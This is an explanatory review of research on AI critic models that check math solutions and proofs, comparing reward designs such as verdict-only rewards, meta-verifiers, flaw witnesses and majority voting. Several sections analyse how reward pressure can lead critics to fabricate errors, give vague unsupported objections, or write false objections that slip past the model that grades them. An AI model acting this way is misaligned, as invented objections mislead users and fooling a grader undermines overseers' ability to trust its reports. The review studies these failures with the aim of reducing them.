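Programs that check answers sometimes mark correct ones as incorrect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) cites an analysis of one math dataset in which over 38% of the responses a rule-based checker marked incorrect were actually correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested checkers on pairs of equivalent answers, and one simple string-based checker rejected 4.8% of them. The percentages aren't comparable, because the first is a share of responses marked incorrect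 and the second is a share of equivalent answers.

DeepCritic's automatic step labels can also be wrong, because they depend on whether another model, Qwen2.5-7B, can finish a solution from a given step. Suppose step 4 is valid but leads to a calculation that Qwen2.5-7B cannot finish, and the real error is in step 6. If the label marks step 4 as the error, a critique earns the reward only by calling a valid step wrong. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring more than half of the attempts from each earlier step to succeed, since a drop from over half to none is less likely at a valid step.

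Wrong labels may have made some trained critics fabricate more errors, but this is still a conjecture. DeepCritic's average F1 over six test sets, four of them from ProcessBench, was 67.1 when trained on human labels and 63.5 when trained on automatic ones, but the human-labeled training set was almost three times as large. F1 also doesn't assess the reasons given in the critiques.

The proportion of flawed solutions in the training data could matter even if every label is right. Suppose a critic cannot tell certain flawed solutions from certain correct ones, and rejects both kinds in six critiques out of eight. A rejection gets +0.58 when the solution is flawed. When the solution is correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so a rejection gets −0.58. With equal numbers of each kind, these values cancel. If 70% of these solutions are flawed, the average for a rejection is 0.7 × 0.58 − 0.3 × 0.58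 ≈ +0.23, and the critic learns to reject more of both kinds.

At least one training set was heavily weighted toward flawed solutions. Before reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues taught DeepCritic to imitate about 4,500 critiques. Their step counts imply that around 4,100, or nine in ten, were of flawed solutions. The calculation above does not apply directly, because imitation involves no reward, but the critic saw few examples of a complete solution being judged correct. Yang and colleagues also filtered the critiques by whether their step judgments matched the human labels, so a critique with the right judgments and an invented reason could pass.

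But the same data also include 738 valid steps that the first critique wrongly rejected before a second critique corrected the mistake. These examples show the critic how to withdraw a false objection. The idea that imbalanced data cause fabricated errors in DeepCritic or any other critic is still a conjecture. One way to test it would be to train the same model on balanced and imbalanced sets and read the false rejections each version produces.

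A critic could also fabricate errors when it is uncertain, because a rejection normally comes with a reason. Suppose the critic has found no error but estimates a probability p that the solution is flawed. The expected reward is p for rejecting and 1 − p for accepting, so rejecting has the higher expected reward whenever p is above 50%. The critic then has to justify a rejection without having found an error, and it gets the same reward for a vague doubt as for a precise false claim.

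Rewarding a rejection only when it names the right step makes this kind of guess less worthwhile. If the critic thinks the solution is flawed with probability p, and has a chance r of naming the right step when it is, the expected reward is pr for rejecting and 1 − p for accepting. Rejecting is therefore better only when p > 1/(1 + r). For r = 0.4, the critic would need to be at least 71% sure that the solution is flawed. If a rejection is rewarded only when its reasons are sound, a critic that has found no error gains almost nothing by rejecting. But it would then also accept flawed solutions in which it suspects an error and can't find one.

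The arithmetic shows what behavior would maximize the reward, but whether critics learn it is conjecture. The steering experiments fit the conjecture, since they suggest that a critic can lean toward a verdict before writing its reasons. The wrong rejections that Elasky and colleagues examined fit it less well. On the ARC puzzles, judges that rejected correct answers typically derived a slightly wrong rule, which suggests that the faulty reasoning led to the verdict. But a judge already leaning toward rejection could derive the same rule, so the transcripts don't show whether the reasoning or the leaning came first.

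### When sound reasons earn the reward indirectly

Defenders of verdict-only training reasonably reply that it should favor sound reasons without anyone having to grade them. A critic that checks the algebra properly will usually reach the right verdict, while one that invents errors will often reject correct solutions.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this for models that solve problems. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and p_c the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages under GRPO are

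sound reasoning: (1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ
unsound reasoning: −p_c(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

The eight critiques of the flawed quadratic illustrate this guarantee for a critic. Three have sound reasons and all reach the right verdict, so p_c = 3/8 and α = 1. Of the five with unsound reasons, three reach the right verdict, so β = 3/5. The formulas give average advantages of +0.58 for sound critiques and −0.35 for unsound ones, as the theorem predicts. But the −0.35 averages two critiques that accept the solution, at −1.73 each, and three that reject it for an invented error, at +0.58 each. Training therefore encourages every critique that fabricates an error, even though it discourages unsound critiques on average. Once no critiques accept the solution, α and β are both 1 and there is no longer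 an indirect reward for sound reasons.

The reply is strongest when unsound reasoning rarely gives the right answer, which makes β small. A numerical answer to a math problem is hard to reach by luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check solutions to 500 MATH problems and found that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. Such answers were less rare among ProcessBench's MATH solutions, which older models had written.

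A critic can get a verdict right by luck much more easily than a critique, because a verdict has only two possible values. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested judges that choose the better of two responses to everyday requests. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of the right choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% of those by a 7-billion-parameter judge. A critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from a human's, so the flaws include nitpicking as well as false claims. *R-Align* (2026) reports that 20.1% to 62.4% of right choices had unsound reasoning behind them, across two judges and three benchmarks, with Gemini 3 Pro assessing the reasoning. These rates probably don't transfer to math critics, because choosing between responses is more subjective than checking algebra, but a math critic's verdict is also a two-way choice that can be right by luck.

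The reply also works only if the verdict depends on the written reasons. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of dependence in small models. They cut off a model's reasoning at different points, made it answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. If the answer was already just as likely near the start, the reasoning had little influence on it.

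Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 reasoning tasks with a reward for the final answer alone. The measured influence of the written reasoning on the answer fell on 19 of the tasks and rose reliably only on those where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where the reasoning had little influence after training, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The model evidently didn't need written reasoning on those tasks, so rewarding its answers did little to improve the reasoning. Similarly, if a critic can often tell from reading a solution whether it is flawed, rewarding its verdicts would do little to improve its written critiques.

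Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, observed the effect in judges trained with GRPO to choose between two responses. They measured how many of the human experts' reasons a judge recovered. When only the choice was rewarded, this score fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on general requests and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. During training, the judge earned nearly the same outcome reward as a second judge also trained to give good reasons, so the decline in its reasons could not be detected from its choices.

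The judge's reasons became vaguer, but the study does not show that they became fabricated. The share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%, and the judge made more general claims, such as that some code had a logical error, without saying where. If math critics changed in the same way, verdict-only training might produce fewer precise false claims like "the right side should be 14" and more unsupported statements that a step is wrong. Such a vague statement can be true of a flawed solution, but on a correct one it is still a fabricated error, and it is harder for a reader to check than a precise claim.

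There is also evidence that the indirect reward improves reasoning. When Wen and colleagues reproduced a training run that rewarded only final answers to math problems, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the start and kept rising. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand. But even after the trained model was answering most of the easier problems correctly, a substantial fraction of its right answers to them had flawed reasoning.

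DeepCritic is weaker evidence but more relevant, because it is a math critic. With its feedback, Qwen2.5-7B turned 4.6% of its MATH500 solutions from wrong to right, compared with 0.8% with feedback from the original model, even though the reward did not depend on the text of the feedback. But Yang and colleagues did not run the same test on the version trained only by imitation, so the improvement may have come from the example critiques rather than the reward.

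The indirect reward should work best for a critic when the labels are accurate, the critic must do the checks to reach a reliable verdict, and the training data include enough correct solutions that inventing errors substantially lowers the critic's reward. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce incorrect reasoning when a model's biases happen to produce right answers. A critic biased toward rejection is one example, because it gets the right verdict on flawed solutions whatever reason it gives.

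## Training experiments that reward the reasons as well as the verdict

DeepCritic shows how reinforcement learning affects false rejections when the reward ignores the reasons. Yang and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to imitate their example critiques, then rewarded it for naming the step with the error, or for reporting no error in a correct solution. They ran the reward stage twice, once on 40,700 human-labeled solutions and once on 14,200 automatically labeled ones. The table gives the share of correct ProcessBench solutions that each version accepted, and the last two rows convert the published percentages into counts.

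| ProcessBench subset | Original model | After imitation | After RL, automatic labels | After RL, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| MATH | 86.0% | 87.7% | 77.3% | 84.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 86.4% | 76.7% | 68.4% | 72.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.9% | 75.1% | 64.3% | 71.0% |
| False rejections, of 1,179 correct solutions | 183 | 203 | 296 | 237 |
| Errors located, of 2,221 flawed solutions | 414 | 815 | 1,135 | 1,218 |

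Reinforcement learning with human labels led the critic to locate 403 more errors and reject 34 more correct solutions. With automatic labels, it located 320 more errors and rejected 93 more correct solutions. Wrong automatic labels could explain the difference, since some may mark a valid step as wrong because Qwen2.5-7B could not continue from it. But the two training sets also differ in size and in their problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

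The extra false rejections all come from the harder subsets. On a second set of grade-school solutions, MR-GSM8K, reinforcement learning with human labels cut false rejections from about 103 to 49 of 693. A 7-billion-parameter model can check grade-school arithmetic, and the reward may have taught it to. On olympiad problems it often can't check the step, so a reward for the verdict favors rejecting whatever looks more likely wrong than right.

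Most of these rejections also seem to recur when the model critiques the same solution again. Taking the majority verdict of eight critiques reduced the human-labeled version's false rejections only from 237 to 223. Voting would have removed many more if they varied at random.

### A misquotation in a printed critique

These counts don't show whether the objections were real. Yang and colleagues print one full critique by the version trained on human labels, and it contains a misquotation. The problem asks for the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. The solution answers 3, but 2⁸ is 256, so the remainder is 1.

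According to step 3 of the solution, multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². The critic accepts this pattern, which is false in general because 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁺¹ = 2²ⁿ⁺¹. It then objects that the step "misuses this to say 2⁸ ≡ 3". Step 3 does not mention 2⁸, and the solution concludes that 2⁸ ≡ 3 only later.

The critic finally rejects step 4 but praises its calculations up to 2⁷, even though the step gives the remainder of 2⁷ as 4 instead of 3. A reward based on the step number would be the same for this critique as for one that described step 4 accurately.

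### Verdicts and revised answers in Critique-RL

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics in two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on a solution agrees with a check of the final answer, and 0 otherwise. For a critic built on Qwen2.5-3B, this raised verdict accuracy on MATH from 66.5% to 78.7%. In preliminary runs on GSM8K, the first stage improved judgments of both right and wrong answers.

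A reward that ignores the reasons therefore does not always make a critic harsher, although it did so with DeepCritic on the harder subsets. But the MATH accuracy is a poor measure of false rejections. The model that wrote the solutions got 36.9% of them right, so a critic with 78.7% accuracy could have rejected anywhere from none to 58% of the right answers.

Xi and colleagues also tried having a second model read the critique and revise its answer, then rewarding the critic based on the result. The critique's text therefore affects the reward, but the reward is for usefulness, not truth. An invented objection could earn it by prompting the second model to recheck its work and find a different, real mistake.

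They compared three versions of this reward. The first gave 1 for a right revised answer, and the second gave the change in correctness between the original and revised answers. Both made the critic too conservative, so it left wrong answers alone. It makes sense that these two behaved alike, because for a given original answer they differ by a constant that does not depend on the critique. The third gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. It made the critic too aggressive, and more right answers became wrong.

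A little arithmetic shows how both failures could arise. Suppose the critic thinks an answer is wrong with probability p. An objection leads the second model to fix a wrong answer with probability f and to spoil a right one with probability s, and without an objection the answer stays as it is. If the reward is 1 for a right revised answer, objecting has the higher expected reward when

pf > (1 − p)s.

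If f and s are equal, the critic should object when p is above 1/2. If wrong answers are harder to fix than right ones are to spoil, the threshold is higher, which favors a conservative critic. If the reward for preserving a right answer is only 0.2, the condition becomes pf > 0.2(1 − p)s, and the threshold for equal f and s falls to 1/6. The critic then gains by objecting to solutions it thinks are probably correct.

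Xi and colleagues' explanation is that these rewards neglect the verdict. Their second stage therefore gives a reward of 1 for a correct revised answer plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, and penalizes the critic for drifting from its first-stage behavior. Verdict accuracy on MATH rose further, to 82.8%, but was 77.7% when they removed the verdict reward and the penalty from this stage. They did not measure whether the critic's objections were true.

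### A second model that checks the objections

DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues released in November 2025, rewards the critic for valid objections. They collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a contest mathematics website, and had a model write proofs and refine them over several rounds. Experts scored a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The first critic learned from these scores alone. Its reward was the closeness of its score to the expert's, multiplied by the result of a format check for set phrases and a boxed score.

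That reward let the critic score a flawed proof correctly while inventing its faults. To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts read the first critic's critiques and score those from 0 to 1 as well. They then trained a meta-verifier to predict the experts' scores. It sees the problem, the proof and the critique, and its instructions are roughly these:

- Give 0 if every defect that the critique names is unfounded.
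- Give 0.5 if some of the defects are unfounded. Also give 0.5 if they all hold up but the critique words something wrongly or gives a score that does not fit them.
- Give 1 otherwise, which includes a critique that finds no defects and gives the proof full marks.

The instructions cover both main kinds of fabricated error. The meta-verifier has to check the critique's description of the proof against the proof itself, which should catch misquotations. It also has to check that each alleged defect exists, which should catch miscalculations and objections to valid algebra.

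The critic's new reward is

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's score. The table applies it to the quadratic from earlier, assuming that the format is right and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes. The flawed version ends with the wrong root, −1, and the expert scores it 0. The correct version scores 1.

| Solution | Critique | R_score | R_meta | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
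| Flawed | Gives 0 for the real error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed | Gives 0 for an invented error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed | Gives 0 for the real error and an invented one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flawed | Gives 1 and names no defect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct | Gives 1 and names no defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Gives 0.5 for an invented slip | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | Gives 0.5 for the unexplained ± | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

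Shao and colleagues designed R_meta for flawed proofs, but it should also help with correct ones. In the earlier example of eight critiques of a valid proof, the score reward alone encouraged two mild objections because four harsher ones received less reward. If all six objections are invented and the meta-verifier catches them, only the two acceptances receive any reward. The mild objections then have an advantage of −0.58, so training discourages them.

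An over-strict objection can keep its half credit because the solution does leave out the ± line, which gives the meta-verifier grounds to call the objection valid. The reward therefore discourages fabricated errors more than excessive strictness. It would help less with a critic like GPT-5.5-xhigh, since Kong and colleagues report that nearly all of its false rejections were over-strict.

The instructions also give a critic that suspects an error but can't find one a reason to avoid specifics. A critique that gives a flawed proof a score of 0 without naming any defect would lose half a point because its score does not fit its findings. It would still earn 0.5, while a critique that invents a defect would earn 0.

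Shao and colleagues used the same idea to train the model that writes the proofs. They had noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof in the same response tends to call it correct, even when the separate critic easily finds flaws. In their training, the model appends a critique of its proof, and its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the product of the critique's R_score and R_meta. A model that writes a proof that scores 0 and accurately explains why it fails gets a reward of 0.24, while one that calls the same proof correct gets nothing. If the model invents a flaw in its own correct proof, its reward falls from 1 to 0.76.

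### What the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 leaves unproved

On held-out proofs, the new reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. If every critique received 0, 0.5 or 1, then 15% to 30% had some fault before and 4% to 8% did after. That would be a large improvement, and it would show that a critic can give better reasons without scoring proofs less accurately.

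But the meta-verifier that measured the improvement also supplied the training reward. The critic may have learned to avoid false objections, to write false objections that the meta-verifier misses, or both. The meta-verifier was trained on the first critic's critiques, so it might be less reliable on the new critic's. Shao and colleagues report no expert scores for the new critiques. Having mathematicians score critiques from both critics, without knowing which critic wrote each one, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

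The meta-verifier's rules also let a critic gain points by objecting less. The meta-verifier ignores errors that the critique missed, and it is instructed to treat a finding of no defects as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. The critic probably did not start accepting everything, because its score accuracy held steady, but it could have dropped its less certain secondary objections while keeping the same scores. That would help readers if those objections were false, but it would hide real errors if they were true.

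The unchanged score accuracy is also a reason to doubt that false rejections fell much. If the first critic had often rejected valid proofs because of invented errors, removing those errors should have made the scores more accurate, unless the critic also began to miss more real flaws. The simplest reading is that most of the improvement came in critiques whose scores were already right. This is an inference, because Shao and colleagues do not report results for valid and flawed proofs separately.

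Their contest results offer some indirect evidence about valid proofs. The system revised its proofs until one passed 64 critiques or it reached a limit, and experts then graded the best proofs. The proofs for fully solved problems had passed all 64 critiques. If each critique had an independent 5% chance of rejecting such a proof, the proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time. But the search selects for proofs that the critic accepts, and a valid proof that it kept rejecting would have gone back for revision.

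### Labels from the critic and the meta-verifier

Shao and colleagues also used the meta-verifier to label new proofs, which replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. The procedure has four steps:

1. The critic writes n separate critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a problem, the meta-verifier gives m assessments, and the critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
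3. If at least k valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no critique's objections hold up, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the proof goes to an expert or out of the training set.

This protects valid proofs from a single invented error, because a low label requires k critiques that each pass a check. Suppose n is 8 and k is 2, and each critique has an independent 5% chance of reporting an invented error that the meta-verifier confirms. If all these critiques give the same low score and no other critique goes lower, a valid proof gets the right label 66% of the time. It is sent to an expert or dropped from the set 28% of the time, and gets a false low score 6% of the time.

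The independence assumption is optimistic, because the same model writes all the critiques and may misread the same step in the same way. If the meta-verifier makes the same mistake, the valid proof gets a low score, and the next critic is rewarded for repeating the objection. Discarding disputed proofs removes some of the valid proofs that the critic most needs to learn to accept.

Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found good agreement between these labels and expert judgments, but they give no figures. They chose the procedure partly because they consider it easier to check a reported problem than to find one. That is plausible when the critique points to a specific line, but less obvious when the objection is that a step in an advanced proof needs more justification.

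### Better error detection or fewer false rejections

Kong and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they trained the same model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, with and without a reward for reasons and reported valid and invalid proofs separately. For that reward, gpt-oss-120b compared each critique with an expert's comments on the same proof and gave it 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0, the scale they also use to score critiques on VerifierBench. This task is easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which has no expert comments to compare against, but it requires an expert annotation for every training proof.

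They tested each version on 94 VerifierBench proofs that they had kept out of training.

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Verdict-only reward | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Rationale reward | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| Rationale reward, more expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Rationale reward, more annotations and repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |

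In Kong and colleagues' experiment, verdict-only training improved error detection but raised the critic's false-rejection rate from 23.9% to 34.5%. With the rationale reward, the critic rejected more invalid proofs, but its false-rejection rate was still 33.9%. Rebalancing the training data with repaired proofs reduced false rejections far more, from 43.2% to 18.6%.

The rationale reward barely changed how critiques handled valid proofs because, on those proofs, it is the same as the verdict-only reward. A critique that accepts a valid proof gets 1 and one that rejects it gets 0, whatever reasons it gives. Intermediate scores apply only to invalid proofs. Unlike DeepSeek's reward, this one can't distinguish an invented error from a true but pedantic remark about a valid proof.

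On invalid proofs, the reward still gives 0.5 to a rejection whose reason is entirely invented. Among the eight critiques of the flawed quadratic, this would mildly discourage the three that invented an error. If only one critique found the real error and five invented one, each of those five would get an advantage of +0.21. The reward therefore works least well on hard proofs, where a critic rarely finds the real error.

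The data were imbalanced because Kong and colleagues chose proofs for annotation as they had for VerifierBench, and many contained errors. Training on more of these annotations made the critic reject more proofs, both valid and flawed. To counter this, they had the models that wrote the flawed proofs repair them using the experts' corrections. The repaired proofs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 accepted added about 1,200 examples of valid proofs to the roughly 2,000 expert annotations.

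This supports the earlier conjecture that a critic trained mostly on flawed solutions learns to reject when it is unsure. But rebalancing may not fully explain it. A repaired proof closely resembles its flawed original, so a critic can't tell the two apart by topic or general style. Training on such pairs could teach it to look for the particular error, while training on unrelated valid proofs might not. Kong and colleagues did not compare repaired proofs with unrelated valid ones.

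The experiments also didn't test the repaired proofs with the verdict-only reward. If that combination also accepted about 81% of the valid proofs, the rationale reward would be unnecessary for reducing false rejections. The two rewards could also depend on each other in a way the table doesn't show.

The test set is small. If about half of the 94 proofs are valid, as in VerifierBench overall, each proof accounts for about two points. The rationale reward's 4.8-point advantage in rejecting invalid proofs is then a difference of two or three proofs, which could easily be chance. The repaired proofs changed acceptance by 24.6 points, or about a dozen proofs, which is much less likely to be chance.

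The critics also accept far fewer valid proofs here than on the full benchmark. The untrained Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepts 76.1%, down from 95.2%, and GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts 63.2%, down from 78.9%. The held-out proofs may be harder to judge, or the setup may differ, since Kong and colleagues' own pipeline gives the critic a reference solution and the ordinary VerifierBench prompt does not. The table's percentages are therefore best compared with each other, not with results from the full benchmark.

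All of these percentages measure verdicts, even for the critics trained on reasons. The final critic rejected fewer valid proofs, but the percentages don't measure how many of its remaining objections were false. Kong and colleagues could find out by sorting those rejections as they sorted the ones by GPT-5.5-xhigh, with a category for invented errors. Their finished system accepts a proof only if all eight critiques accept it, which lowers acceptance of valid proofs slightly, to 79.4%.

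### Rewarding reasons in judges of everyday responses

Wang, Liu and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, ran a similar comparison with judges that choose the better of two responses. Their training data covers general conversation, code, science and several languages, so most of it is not mathematics. Human experts had explained their choices, and GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons. A model then matched the judge's reasons to the human ones, using each human reason at most once.

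Their reward multiplies a 1 or 0 for the right choice by a score for the reasons:

R_rationale = (1/H) Σ P(k),

where H is the number of human reasons, the sum runs over the positions k at which the judge's reason matches a human one, and P(k) is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match. Suppose the human gave two reasons and the judge lists three. If the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83. If its second and third match, the score falls to (1/2 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.58.

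A false reason therefore lowers the judge's score if it is at the top of the list, but not if it is at the end. If the first two reasons match, the score is 1 even if the third is false. This reward is good at encouraging a judge to find the important points and put them first, but it would do little to stop a critic from adding invented errors after a real one.

With the combined reward, the judge recovered 37% of the human reasons, up from 25%, whereas training on the choice alone lowered the share to 21%. In creative writing, which was not in the training data, the combined reward raised the share only from 24% to 25%. The combined reward also cut one-sided praise, which had spread under choice-only training, to 0.05% of the judge's reasons.

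These measurements are more independent than DeepSeek's because different companies' models handled training and testing. A small Qwen model supplied the training reward, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, matched the judge's reasons with human reasons in the final test. But the score only measures agreement with the human reasons, so a judge can mention a real flaw that the human overlooked and get no credit for it.

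Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge for its reasons but not its choices, and its choices began to contradict its reasons. Similarly, when Xi and colleagues rewarded the critic only for revised answers, its verdicts got worse. In both cases, adding a reward for the verdict helped.

On the math portion of JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the study's combined reward raised a 14-billion-parameter judge from 78.6% to 91.1%. The scores are consistent with a set of 56 questions, so the gain would be about seven questions. A 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.1% with either reward. On the math portion of another benchmark, RM-Bench, the smaller judge gained 3.1 points and the larger one lost 0.4. In these tests a judge chooses between two responses and never has to declare a single solution free of errors, so these scores don't measure how often it would reject a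 correct one.

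## Checks on a claimed error before it counts

A system can also deal with false objections without retraining the critic, by testing each objection before acting on it. For example, it can demand evidence or ask the critic again to see whether the objection recurs. Most of the results below are still counts of verdicts, but two of the studies also count individual objections.

### Demanding a flaw witness

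*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, a single-author study from June 2026, tests the requirement for a flaw witness on 21 AI-written proofs. The problems come from FirstProof, a collection of questions that mathematicians met in their own research. Experts judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid.

The checking agent is OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. It works as follows:

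1. It splits the proof into single deductions and gives each the status "open".
2. It tries to write out each deduction in full, with the same conclusion and the same line of argument. If it succeeds and can prove or cite every outside result it used, it marks the step "verified".
3. It may mark a step "flawed" only if it can exhibit a false statement, an invalid inference, a contradiction with a verified step, or a misapplied theorem. If it merely fails to complete the deduction, the step stays open.
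4. A second pass tries to overturn each "flawed" mark. The agent keeps the original sentence word for word, looks up the relevant definitions, and asks whether the witness really shows that the sentence is wrong. If not, the step becomes open again.

These rules restrict what the agent can call an error, but they don't prevent false rejections. The agent accepts a proof only when every step is verified and rejects it after five rounds in a row without progress, so it can reject a valid proof without claiming any error. Such a rejection is just as wrong as one based on a fabricated error, but it is more honest because the reader learns which step the agent couldn't complete.

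The table gives averages over three runs. An invalid proof counts as caught only if the critic also identified a faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Agent with flaw witnesses | 8 | 10 |

The agent accepted about as many valid proofs as the simpler methods, and its overall score of 18 out of 21 matched that of the sentence-by-sentence method. The methods may differ in why they reject valid proofs. According to the study, the simpler methods did so partly over logical gaps that did not exist, while all three of the agent's false rejections came from unstated conventions.

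Two of the three proofs invert the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem describes as positive semidefinite. Specialists assume that these entries are nonzero in this setting, but a positive semidefinite matrix can have a zero on its diagonal, so the agent's witness is a real counterexample to the literal statement. It survived the second pass even though that pass is supposed to overturn objections about unstated conventions. The third proof relies on a group being linear (faithfully representable by matrices), which specialists in the area take for granted.

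Accepting eight of 11 valid proofs is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from 39% to 94%, so the sample is too small to establish much. One person designed the agent, ran it and interpreted its failures. The paper is also inconsistent about how the simpler methods did on the invalid proofs. Its introduction says the standard method caught 8 of 10, its table gives between 7.67 and 9, and a later passage says the simpler methods "entirely failed" to detect the flawed statements.

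A much simpler prompt did even better: Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". The study suggests that Gemini may have learned from public discussion of FirstProof, which is plausible, but GPT-5.4 could have done so too. The study discarded runs whose logs mention FirstProof, but this would not catch everything a model had memorized.

### Majority votes

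If a false objection is a random slip, it should disappear when the critic tries again. Zhou and colleagues tested this by sampling several critiques of each solution and taking the majority verdict. The table gives the share of correct solutions accepted under the strict prompts, except for FARE-20B, a critic fine-tuned from gpt-oss-20b, which was given the prompt used in its training. The ProcessBench figures combine its four subsets.

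| Critic | Benchmark | One critique | Majority of 4 | Majority of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-thinking | Hard2Verify | 78.6% | 88.9% | 92.1% |
| FARE-20B | Hard2Verify | 76.2% | 85.7% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ProcessBench | 58.6% | 66.7% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | ProcessBench | 82.5% | 82.4% | – |

For Qwen3-8B-thinking, eight votes removed most of the false rejections. The critic located errors in 18.8% of flawed solutions, up only slightly from 18.0%, and the voting took almost eight times as much computation.

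The answer format may have helped, because critiques that accept a solution all give the same answer, −1, while false rejections can name different steps. Suppose three of eight critiques accept a correct solution, two place the error at step 2, two at step 4 and one at step 5. If the most common answer wins, the solution passes even though most of the critiques rejected it. When an error is real, more of the critiques should name the same step.

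Voting did not help Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench, and on the Omni-MATH subset acceptance fell from 75.5% to 71.4%. The single critiques always used the model's most likely next word while the votes used random sampling, so voting may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, voting cannot remove an objection that the critic makes most of the time.

*ScalePRM* produces training labels by applying the vote to each step separately, using 16 critiques. The researchers annotated 788 steps without seeing the labels. The voted labels matched their annotations on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for labels from a single critique. The researchers also tried having the model review its own critique for wrongly flagged steps and other mistakes. Critics trained on the step-by-step votes scored higher on ProcessBench than critics trained on the reviewed critiques, but the voting used far more computation.

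### Eight critiques that must all agree

A system can also accept a proof only when every critique accepts it. This catches more real errors, but a single false objection is then enough to reject a valid proof. Kong and colleagues used this rule with eight critiques in their finished system, whose critic accepts 81.4% of valid proofs in a single pass. If the eight verdicts were independent, the chance that all of them accept a valid proof would be

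0.814⁸ ≈ 0.19.

The system actually accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs, a loss of about one proof.

The critic must therefore give nearly the same verdict on a valid proof every time. Suppose it always accepts 79.4% of the valid proofs and accepts each of the others with probability q. The single-pass rate then requires

0.794 + 0.206q = 0.814,

so q is about 0.1. In this simple model, the critic rejects about a fifth of the valid proofs nine times out of ten. All eight critiques would reject about 9% of the valid proofs, whereas with independent verdicts this would happen to roughly one in 700,000. Eight matching rejections from one model are therefore much weaker evidence of a real error than they look.

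The critic's misses are also correlated. Requiring eight acceptances raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, but it would have risen close to 100% if the misses were independent. The extra critiques were still worthwhile, because they caught several more invalid proofs while wrongly rejecting only about one more valid proof.

A critic that consistently rejects a correct proof may be too strict. If the proof omits a line, the line is missing on every reading, so a critic with too high a standard will keep objecting to it, while a critic's own arithmetic slip may not recur. But fabricated errors can also recur, like the wrong program trace that one critic repeated in the debates studied by Elasky and colleagues. The verdicts alone don't show whether a proof was rejected for the same reason each time, but comparing the eight critiques of each rejected proof would.

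### Reviewing a bug report

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes an optional check between the bug report and the repair. The model reviews each item in the report and deletes any that is not a real issue. It then revises the solution using the remaining items, and the cycle repeats. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five critiques.

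If a false objection survives the review, the model considers it again during revision. If the model disagrees with an objection, its instructions encourage it to rewrite the passage so that the critic is less likely to misunderstand it. This works well for over-strict objections, since adding the line x − 3 = ±2 to the quadratic solution is easier than arguing about whether it was necessary. It can also help with the claim that the right side "should be 14". There is nothing to correct, but the model can add the intermediate line x² − 6x + 9 = 4.

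A false objection therefore usually wastes a round of revision instead of the whole solution. But the model could accept the objection and replace a correct step with a wrong one, as may have happened in the experiments by Tang and colleagues.

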